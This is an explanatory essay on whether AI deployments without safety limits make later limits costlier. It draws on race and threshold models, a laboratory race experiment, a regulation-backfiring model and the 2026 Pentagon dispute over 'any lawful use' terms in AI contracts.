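# Does each AI deployment without safety limits make the next limit more costly?

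## The argument and how to test it

Companies that build AI systems usually limit what customers may do with them. A contract may rule out a use, engineers may train a model to refuse certain requests, and a legislature may require tests before release. Here, "constraint" means any safety limit on how people build, release or use a product, whether a company, a contract, a law or a treaty sets it. Some people who worry about competition in AI claim that constraints weaken cumulatively. They argue that each product released without a given constraint makes that constraint harder for everyone else to keep or establish.

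A hypothetical supplier sells an AI model to a large employer under a contract that bars the employer from using it to read staff members' private messages. At renewal, the employer asks the supplier to drop the clause because a rival supplier has already dropped its own. The risk to staff hasn't changed, but insisting on the clause now costs the supplier more. In this invented example, the contract is worth $10 million a year. When every supplier had the clause, refusing to drop it carried a 5% chance of losing the sale, an expected loss of $500,000. With a willing rival in the market, the chance is 50% and the expected loss is $5 million, ten times as much. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) describes a similar real negotiation, in which one AI company had reportedly accepted terms that another refused.

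The cost of a constraint is whatever a party gives up by keeping or adopting it, including sales, speed, political support and military advantage.

### The loop

Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A company releases or sells a product without a constraint that others keep, propose or used to keep. This is an unconstrained deployment, even if the product carries other limits.
2. Buyers, rivals, investors and officials notice, and adjust what they ask for, offer or tolerate.
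3. Their adjustments raise the cost of that same constraint for anyone who still keeps it or wants to introduce it.
4. Some of those parties find the cost too high. They drop the constraint, weaken it or give up on adopting it.
5. Their next product goes out without it. That is another unconstrained deployment, and the process returns to step 1.

Companies have described step 4 themselves. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research, an executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

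Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) come closest to stating the whole loop in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They argue that each time companies deploy a generation of AI systems without catastrophe, people accept more as safe, and stricter standards become harder to argue for. The idea comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger. NASA's engineers knew that the rubber seals in the booster rockets were eroding, but each time a shuttle returned safely, the next launch became easier to approve. This happened mostly within NASA and its contractors, and it could have happened without any rival. The account therefore explains how a past deployment can weaken the case for caution, but it doesn't explain the employer's bargaining power.

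Each link in the loop needs its own evidence, because support for one link does not carry over to the rest. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same point about chains of events that might end in catastrophe.

Competition feeds on itself whether the loop is weak or strong, but a strong loop warrants much more concern. Suppose one unconstrained deployment leads, through steps 2 to 4, to *r* further ones on average. Those lead to *r*² more, and so on, for a total of 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *r*) if *r* is below 1. If *r* is 0.5, the process dies out after an average of two deployments, including the first. If *r* is 0.9, the average is ten. If *r* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the process stops only when no companies are left that still keep the constraint.

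### How a deployment could raise the cost

The employer in the example gained an outside option, which is what a negotiator can get elsewhere if the talks fail. An outside option helps only if the rival's product is a near substitute and switching is cheap. Large buyers value alternatives. The US Defense Department said its agreements with seven AI companies would prevent "AI vendor lock", according to PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute*.

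A rival's release can also change how a company measures its own risk. The company may consider marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what is already available, instead of total risk. Once a rival has released a similar model without a safeguard, keeping that safeguard seems to prevent less harm. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks (policies on which AI capabilities call for which safeguards) refer in some way to risk relative to competitors. The paper describes how safeguards could then erode suddenly, when a single defector sets off many others, or slowly, as small increases in risk build up unnoticed. This process lowers a safeguard's apparent benefit rather than raising its cost, but the difference is slight for an employee who must justify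 the expense to a manager.

Precedent could also make the next limit harder to keep. Volokh's *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), a study of how one legal or political decision makes another more likely, observes that people often take a practice's existence as evidence that it is acceptable. A precedent can also become a rule. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) reported that draft federal purchasing guidance would add the words "all lawful uses" to procurement language, which would turn a term from particular negotiations into a default. But a supplier that wants to keep a limit can cite precedents too. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) reports that contractors restrict the government's use of their products all the time.

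Deployments also give people a stake in resisting later limits. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe the Collingridge dilemma: while a technology is new, nobody knows enough about its effects to control it well, and by the time the effects are clear, too many people depend on it for control to be easy. Volokh describes a political form of this, in which gun registration burdensome enough to discourage some people from buying guns reduces the number of voters who would resist confiscation. An unconstrained product instead adds users and suppliers who will resist a later limit. The stakes can become very large. By July 2026, roughly 40% of the stock market depended on expectations about AI, and about a third of US wealth was in the same shares, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Those figures cover the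 whole AI boom, including products with many constraints, so they show how big a constituency can get but are little evidence of whether unconstrained products built it.

Finally, market share may move to the less constrained supplier, which can then spend more on its next model, while its more careful rival has less money and bargaining power. Grey and Segerie describe how companies respond to this threat. One firm cuts safety testing to launch sooner, which improves its own prospects and worsens everyone else's, so the others cut theirs to catch up. They all end up with roughly the market positions they started with and less safety than any of them wanted. This is a race to the bottom, in which competitors weaken their standards because each fears losing to those with weaker ones. Market share hardly moves when every firm matches the cut, so a lasting shift requires at least one firm to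 keep its safety testing in place.

### How a deployment could lower it

Visible harm can make limits on AI easier to impose. In March 2026, Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said that growing evidence of chatbots' risks to children had united politicians from left and right, and that mandatory testing before release might follow (Axios, *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, 2026). A politician who once lost support for backing such a law may now gain votes by backing it. Courts can also give companies a reason to keep their safeguards. Williams and colleagues point out that a firm which recognises a risk, installs a safeguard and later weakens it to match a competitor will struggle to argue that the resulting harm was unforeseeable. They also expect a slower backlash when risk rises gradually, so these pressures depend on harm that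 people can see and trace to a product.

Experience is another route, and the more hopeful half of the Collingridge dilemma. Wide use reveals failures that laboratory tests would have missed, and later entrants can copy the fixes without repeating the mistakes. In Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's model (*AI Safety and Competition*, 2026), the advantage of moving first can push firms to deploy too early, but firms may also wait when a rival releases first, because they can learn from its experiment for free.

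Customers and staff sometimes prefer the stricter company. After Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days, Axios reported. Technology workers supported the company and urged Amazon and Microsoft to follow its example, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*. Williams and colleagues call the commercial benefit of being stricter a "trust premium". If it is large enough, competitors strengthen their own standards to win it, creating a race to the top. But most customers cannot easily judge how safe an AI system is, as Grey and Segerie point out.

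Strict laws can also spread from one government to another. An alarming release may prompt one government to pass a strict law, which others then copy. A company that already complies in one place pays little to comply in the next, and it stops losing sales to rivals once the same rule binds them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) claims that early AI governance had network effects of this kind, citing the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement on AI risk by a group of governments, and the public AI safety institutes that followed. The effect of a law also depends on whom it binds. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modelled a regulator, the creator of a general-purpose AI system and a specialist firm that adapts it. They found that weak rules for the specialist alone could backfire, while suitable standards for both firms worked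 as a commitment device and produced more safety and better performance than no regulation.

The drug industry suggests that such pressures can together keep competition from eroding safety. Drug makers compete fiercely to reach the market, but Grey and Segerie note that they rarely race to the bottom on safety, because regulators can refuse approval, injured patients can sue, and doctors and insurers favour medicines with a good record.

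### Races and ratchets

In a race, everyone is under pressure now. A ratchet moves easily in one direction and resists moving back, so past deployments change the pressure people face later. If there was only a race and the rival supplier in the opening example went bankrupt overnight, the clause on private messages would be easy to insist on again at the next renewal. With a ratchet, it would still be hard to insist on, because the employer has by now built a monitoring department around the permission, or because officials have written the looser terms into their purchasing rules.

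Much of the evidence about AI competition concerns races, but a ratchet also requires some form of memory. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. But the survey defined competitive dynamics as developers or states rushing out AI systems for advantage, which is a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also studied a race, and found that players who lag behind choose the unsafe option more often in the laboratory.

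Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, gives the standard example of a process in which earlier outcomes change the odds of later ones. An urn holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The chance of drawing red next is two in three after one red draw and eleven in twelve after ten in a row. Early draws have large effects on the mix, later draws barely alter it, and nobody can tell at the outset which colour will dominate.

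The urn's symmetry is a problem for the argument about AI, because the same process could just as readily favour constrained products. *Path Dependence*, an article on economic history, explains that new railway lines have nearly always taken the gauge of the lines they connect to. Existing lines rarely convert unless their neighbours do. This process would also preserve a good gauge as reliably as a bad one. Anyone who expects AI practices to loosen must therefore show that they are hard to reverse and explain why early adoption favours the less constrained product. Pierson complicates the argument further by noting that, in the broader sense of path dependence, a step in one direction may matter because it provokes a reaction in another.

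### Every deployment, or some

The strong version of the claim is that every AI deployment without safety limits makes the next limit harder to enact or keep. One clear counterexample would refute it, such as a release after which the limit it lacked became easier to enact or keep. The rankings in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) are poor evidence for this purpose. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, fell from fourth to seventh in the same market and period, but one company can rise only if another falls, and neither change measures how hard a limit was to enact or keep.

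The weak version of the argument is that some deployments raise the cost of the next limit under stated conditions. This is much easier to defend, but if the conditions are chosen after the outcome is known, the claim fits any result. The mechanisms above suggest conditions that can be stated beforehand. The cost should rise when the rival product is a close substitute, when harm is slow or hard to trace, when buyers cannot recognise the safer product, and when no authority binds all the competitors. Under the opposite conditions, the cost should stay the same or fall.

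A sceptic may reply that a limit worth having yesterday is still worth having today, whatever a rival has done. Volokh takes this kind of objection seriously, arguing that slippery slopes would be unlikely if voters were fully rational, had unlimited time and ranked policies along a single line with one favourite point, since an unpopular measure would stay unpopular. Precedent does seem to depend on people falling short of that ideal, but the outside option does not. A perfectly rational supplier that values the privacy clause exactly as much as before may still drop it because keeping it now costs more. Even a supplier that is right that the rival's case was different can lose the contract, because, as Volokh points out, other people may not draw the line in the same place.

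### Four tests

Four questions separate the cases that support the argument from those that only resemble it:

1. Did the cost of the same constraint rise?
2. Did the deployment cause the rise, or did a common cause, such as a change of government, lie behind both?
3. Was a move down easier than a move up?
4. Did the effect last?

A case that passes only the first two is evidence of a race. A ratchet has to pass all four.

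The test of cost should compare the same limit over time. A company that abandons a limit hasn't shown that the limit became more costly, since its engineers may have found that the safeguard did nothing or that another worked better. Better evidence would be lost contracts, delays or votes, or a change in the difference between what buyers would pay for a product with the limit and for one without it.

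Causation is harder to establish because governments and large buyers can change conditions across a whole market at once. A 2023 order by President Biden required developers of powerful AI models to tell the government about their safety work. President Trump rescinded it, which Grey and Segerie attribute to the political transition. In January 2026, according to the legal publication Lawfare, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts within 180 days. A buyer who changes the terms for every supplier makes it harder for each one to refuse, even if no rival has given way.

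Barkett and colleagues propose a partial test for companies' own policies. A firm's revisions to its rules should follow new information about safety if the firm is learning, and competitive events if competition is eroding the rules. Timing alone can mislead, so a stronger test would compare two similar buyers under the same government, only one of which could get the product without safety limits.

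*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) offers three useful signs for the test of direction: routine decisions drift one way, reversing a step is harder than taking it, and one can identify who or what blocks the reversal. The study found a ratchet only in certain institutional arrangements, not in welfare AI as such, and it attributed the asymmetry to the everyday political inputs that get locked in rather than to lock-in itself. In the opening example, the supplier can remove its clause with one signature, but restoring it might require the consent of every large customer. The test applies equally to tightening. A safety rule that a government can pass quickly but that industry needs years to remove is also a ratchet, toward stricter limits.

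How long an effect must persist to count as lasting depends on the constraint. A reasonable minimum is that it survives one contract renewal, one revision of the company's policy or one election, whichever applies. Anthropic's rise in the App Store does not yet meet this minimum, because the report covered only a few days. Any answer about disputes that began in 2026 is provisional, whereas arms treaties and car safety ratings have decades of records.

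## Models and laboratory experiments on races

### A race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team's capability, *c*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete precautions. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

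If there is no disaster, the winning team receives a payoff of 1 and every other team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. A disaster leaves every team with 0. Teams don't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

In an example with two teams, *µ* and *e* both equal 1, and neither team knows how capable it or its rival is. If both take complete precautions, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54, so the other team has a reason to cut its safety too. When both teams reach 0.5, each has an expected payoff of 0.25. A team that then went down to 0.4 would win more often, but its expected payoff would fall to 0.24. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither team can gain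 by changing its safety level alone. The chance of disaster is now 50%, and both teams are worse off than if they had kept complete precautions.

The same reasoning works for any number of teams, *n*. A small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the cut raises the team's expected payoff by ε*se*/*µ*. It also lowers that payoff by ε/*n*, because the extra risk matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if *µ* is at least *en*.

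Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Enmity between teams raises the danger in all three cases. Extra teams usually raise it too, but if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, more teams make the race safer, because at least one is likely to be strong enough to win carefully. Knowledge of capabilities also raises the danger, which surprised the researchers. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking more risks. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team needs only to stay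 ahead of the runner-up, and a narrow lead leaves it little room for precautions.

Newer models keep this structure and change what the firms can do. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, this is because a firm that stays out would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), too, racing is the only rational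 strategy unless something changes the payoffs. Legal liability can change them by making an unsafe deployment more expensive, and sharing the prize can change them by making it less valuable to come first.

Armstrong and colleagues describe a "persistent ratchet effect", in which each team slightly reduces its precautions in response to the others. In the two-team example, the best response to a completely safe rival is a safety level of 0.82. The best response to 0.82 is 0.70, then 0.62, and so on down to 0.5. But safety levels can also rise. Against a rival with no precautions, the best response is 0.33, then 0.44, then 0.48, and so on up to 0.5. The teams reach the same level from either direction, and only the pressure they are under at the time keeps them there.

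This is a model of a race rather than a ratchet, because the teams choose once and the game ends when one of them wins. There is no earlier deployment that could change the cost of a later precaution. The upward replies also mean that a team that credibly becomes safer gives its rival a reason to do the same. UChicago Harris reports a similar result for the newer model, in which rivals slow down when one firm commits to going slower.

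### Thresholds and memory

A deployment matters later only if someone's later choice depends on it. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978), a sociology paper, offers a simple way to model this dependence. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person finds acting worthwhile.

Suppose five firms all keep the same constraint. Firm A will drop it whatever the others do. B will drop it once one other firm has, C once two have, D once three have and E once four have. After A drops it, B, C, D and E follow in turn, because each firm that drops the constraint brings the total to the number the next firm requires.

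If B's threshold is 2 instead of 1, A still drops the constraint, but no other firm is willing to follow after a single defection, so four of the five firms keep it. The same action by A leads either all the other firms or none of them to drop the constraint, depending on whether another firm was waiting for exactly one rival to move.

This is hard to see from averages, since the mean threshold in the example rises only from 2 to 2.2. Granovetter makes the point with a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, and all 100 end up rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only one person would riot. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

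The effect also occurs with less regular thresholds. Granovetter gave the 100 people normally distributed thresholds (a bell curve) with a mean of 25. As the spread of the thresholds increased, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2. When he gave friends more influence than strangers, the riot of 100 became fragile, and in most of the versions he simulated the most common result was a single rioter. Firms also watch some competitors more closely than others, so a defection by a close rival may influence a firm more than several by distant ones.

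In this simple version, nobody who joins the riot ever leaves it. The model therefore assumes that joining is permanent and cannot explain why it would be. It also does not cover the case where firms can go back to using safety limits.

Suppose each of the five firms restores the constraint whenever the number of rivals without it falls below the firm's threshold. With the original thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, a law that binds only A then leads the other four to restore the constraint too. E now has three rivals without the constraint instead of four, so it returns, and D, C and B return after it. If the law expires, A drops the constraint and the other four follow, so the market's state depends only on the current pressure.

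With thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3 and 4, the outcome depends on past events. Suppose B drops the constraint for a temporary reason, such as a bad quarter. C, D and E follow. When B's finances recover, it has no reason to restore the constraint because all four rivals are operating without it, so the brief lapse has a permanent effect. A brief improvement can also have a permanent effect. If B later restores the constraint for a while, E, D and C restore it in turn. Only A is then without the constraint, so B keeps it.

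Thresholds can thus make a market's standards depend on its history without favouring looser ones, as with the coloured balls in the urn. A downward ratchet also requires that restoring limits be harder than dropping them. For example, customers might have built their businesses around the unconstrained product, so that a firm that dropped its limits after two rivals did would restore them only if all its rivals did.

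### A race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports how people behaved in a simulated AI race played for money. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and matched them in pairs. Each participant played a company. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half, and then saw what the other had chosen. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last.

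In each round, players earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, which players split if they tied. The winner, but not the loser, could then lose everything earned in the race, and the risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. It was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round, and half that for one who had chosen it in half the rounds.

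Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered predictions that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general appetite for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither of these two main predictions. The findings about rivals and race position come from later exploratory analyses, so they need confirmation with new participants.

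The high rate in the 10% group isn't evidence of a harmful race, because the risk was so low that two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 units each, against 59 for two who always chose Safe. At a maximum risk of 60%, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 27 units each, and at 90% about 7. Only the players in those two groups had a common interest in safety that competition could damage.

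#### What the rival's last move did

The opponent's previous move was the most reliable predictor of a player's next move. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent played Unsafe as after the opponent played Safe, controlling for race position and the player's own last move. That would raise a 45% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 66%. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, analysed the same data with a different method and attributed 48% of the predictive weight to the opponent's last move and 6% to the player's own. The second analysis shows that the result does not depend on the statistical method, but it is not a replication because it uses the same participants.

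Choosing Safe instead of Unsafe lowered a player's payoff for the round by 1.4 units whatever the opponent did (from 2.4 to 1 against a Safe opponent, and from 2 to 0.6 against an Unsafe one). A rival's Unsafe move therefore didn't change the immediate loss from choosing Safe, but players still tended to copy the move. They may have expected the rival to keep choosing Unsafe and feared losing the prize, or they may have wanted to retaliate. In either case, the experiment shows that people can abandon a precaution after a rival does, even when the immediate loss from keeping it hasn't changed.

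The evidence that falling behind leads players to take more risk is weaker than the experiment's title suggests. In the fullest analysis, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26% when both players had just chosen Safe. That result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left players' first-round choices out of the calculation (*p* = 0.113). For players whose own last move was Unsafe, the combined estimates show a slight effect in the opposite direction, with leaders taking more risk.

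#### Did safety spread as easily as risk?

In a downward ratchet, players in the experiment would imitate Unsafe moves more than Safe ones. The main analysis can't measure this directly because it records the opponent's last move as either Safe or Unsafe, which gives the difference between the two responses but not the strength of each. Separating them would take a neutral comparison, such as rounds in which players couldn't see their opponent's last move.

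The estimates provide only indirect evidence, but they show no sign that leaving safety was easier than returning to it. Among players who had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 1.8, compared with a Safe move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the ratio was about 2.7. So the opponent's behaviour seemed to matter at least as much to players who might return to safety as to players who might leave it. The difference between the ratios is statistically weak. In the preregistered type of analysis, the ratios were 1.3 and 1.8, and the effect of the opponent's move narrowly missed statistical significance.

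Playing Unsafe in one round also didn't make a player more likely to play it in the next, once the analysis took the opponent into account. People who played Unsafe in the first round chose it somewhat more often later. The first choice could have encouraged the later ones, but it could equally be that some people are more willing to take risks throughout.

#### Strategies that spread by imitation

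Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model, in which players gradually copy the strategies that earn the most. Researchers had already used evolutionary models of AI races to study how regulation and other incentives change the amount of unsafe play, but those models often left out players who respond to their rival's last move. The new model has four strategies: always play Safe, always play Unsafe, start Safe and then copy the opponent, and start Unsafe and then copy the opponent.

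Two players meet at random and compare expected earnings, *f*. The one using strategy B switches to strategy A with probability 1/(1 + exp[−β(*f*<sub>A</sub> − *f*<sub>B</sub>)]). The larger β is, the more reliably players copy the better earner. Occasionally a player switches at random. When β is large, the strategy of always playing Unsafe dominates at a maximum risk of 10%, the copier that starts Unsafe at 60%, and the copier that starts Safe at 90%.

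Unconditional safety never survives in this model. A player who opens with one Unsafe move and then copies an opponent who always plays Safe stays half a step ahead for the rest of the race and wins the prize almost without risk. This is close to a ratchet, because the opponent can't close the gap by continuing to play Safe, but an Unsafe move can still cancel the lead. When the maximum risk is 90%, the same half-step gap favours a copier who opens with a Safe move. Only the winner bears the risk in this model, so coming second is safest, but few real races protect the loser in this way.

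With a large β, the model fits people's behaviour badly. It predicts Unsafe rates of 99%, 98% and 2% in the three groups, as Pham and colleagues report, but participants' actual rates were 64%, 56% and 56%. Fernández Domingos and Han got a better fit by making imitation much less sensitive to earnings and random switching more common. This version reproduces the modest differences between groups, but earnings explain much less of what people did.

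#### From £2 to a company

The prize of 100 units was worth £2, and participants could earn at most £5 on top of a fixed £2 for about 20 minutes. Their choices could not hurt anyone outside the pair. A company has more to lose from a reckless release, which can drive away customers and staff and lead to lawsuits, but it also has far more to gain from winning, and its investors may press it to hurry. Higher stakes could therefore make real decisions safer or less safe than those in the experiment.

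Every participant also had a rival, so the researchers couldn't measure how much competition had added to Unsafe play by comparing them with a group that worked alone. The rates also depend heavily on who is playing. Pham and colleagues gave the same race to seven AI models, whose Unsafe rates over the first five rounds ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. The human rate is therefore a poor forecast of what company leaders would do. The tendency to match a rival may carry over better, since it also appears in many experiments on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do.

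### A minimum standard that lowers safety

In all these models, looser behaviour begins with a competitor, but it can also begin with a rule, as in the backfiring model by Laufer and colleagues. In that model, the developer of the general-purpose system moves first and the specialist second. Each can pay to improve the product's safety and performance, and they share the revenue.

In the basic example, two firms split the revenue equally, every unit of safety adds one unit of revenue, and a firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, each firm adds 0.25, because beyond that point the extra cost exceeds its half of the extra revenue. The finished product therefore has a safety level of 0.5.

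Suppose a regulator now requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.4, which the product already exceeds. The rule lets the developer add nothing and leave the specialist to supply the whole 0.4, because the specialist cannot sell the product otherwise. The developer's gain from safety rises from 0.19 to 0.20, since it gives up a little revenue but saves its entire cost. The specialist does only what the rule requires, and the final level falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

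The table shows the example's results under different rules. Each firm's "net gain" is its share of the revenue from safety minus its spending on safety.

| Minimum required | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's net gain | Specialist's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 from the specialist | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
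| 0.6 from the specialist | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| 0.3 from the developer and 0.6 in the finished product | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

A minimum of 0.6 for the specialist alone raises safety, but the specialist pays for the whole increase. It stays in business only because it also earns money from performance, and a much higher minimum would drive it out unless the developer contributed. Minimums for both firms produce the same safety and leave both better off than with no rule. Each would be willing to do more if it could rely on the other, and the rule removes the temptation to hold back.

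Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this general form, some weak minimum for the specialist will backfire whenever both firms would have invested in both safety and performance without regulation. In their simulations, backfiring still occurred when the firms could renegotiate their revenue shares. A minimum that applies only to the developer never backfires.

The cause is free-riding between business partners, not a race between rivals, and Laufer and colleagues leave competition among several developers or specialists to future work. Their game ends after one product, so it doesn't model the cost of a later rule. But the payoffs in the table suggest who would support one. Under the weak minimum of 0.4, both firms would gain from switching to the shared standard, the specialist by a great deal. Under the minimum of 0.6 for the specialist alone, the developer would lose almost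 a third of its net gain by switching, so it would have a reason to fight the change. A rule that raised safety could therefore make the next one harder to pass.

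## Military contracts and the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google chose not to renew the contract and pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Maven continued with other suppliers, but Google kept its pledge for more than six years. In January 2024, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, deleted its ban on "military and warfare" uses but still forbade customers to develop weapons with its models. Google removed its pledge in February 2025, and its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI. By then the large AI companies were competing for defence work, and the debate was about what the contracts should forbid rather than whether to sell to the military.

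### Two limits that cost little

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided part of the dispute, sets out the uncontested facts. From March 2025 the agencies had access, through Anthropic's partners, to Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and attacks it without a human decision.

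These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what military users asked Claude Gov to do and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

For about two years the limits seem to have done little harm to Anthropic's government business. During that time the Pentagon cleared the company to support top-secret projects, after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A month later the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, agreed to make Claude Gov available to all three branches of government. Claude was also the only model of its kind on the military's classified networks, so users there who disliked the terms had no comparable alternative.

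### The demand

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic privately agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare, which later became the subject of the public dispute.

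In a memo on 9 January 2026, Hegseth turned the demand for "any lawful use" terms into a policy for all the department's AI contracts, promising "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". Meanwhile, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was exchanging drafts by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

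In February, Axios reported that xAI had accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work, which made another supplier available. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department "had many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised them.

He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier through which someone might sabotage or spy on government systems. Or he might obtain Claude without the limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

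Anthropic refused on 26 February, the same week it dropped an unrelated pledge to pause development. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on non-military work. On 3 March he signed the formal designation, and the department gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

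The negotiations had not quite ended. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What the rivals signed

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which allowed all lawful purposes, within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI said that the contract also excluded mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, and that it would keep control of the safeguards by running the models in its own cloud. Critics replied that the published terms mostly restated existing law. Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

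Within days, OpenAI and the Pentagon revised the agreement to state that nobody would intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed the announcement.

The Pentagon had thus accepted wording from OpenAI that was close to one of the limits over which it was expelling Anthropic. It appears to have objected mainly to a supplier deciding when a limit applied. Michael complained in a court declaration that Anthropic had offered to make exceptions to its limits, but only if the department telephoned in real time to ask. A supplier could still easily get the department to promise to obey the law, but one that sought a promise going further than the law, and the right to interpret it, now risked expulsion.

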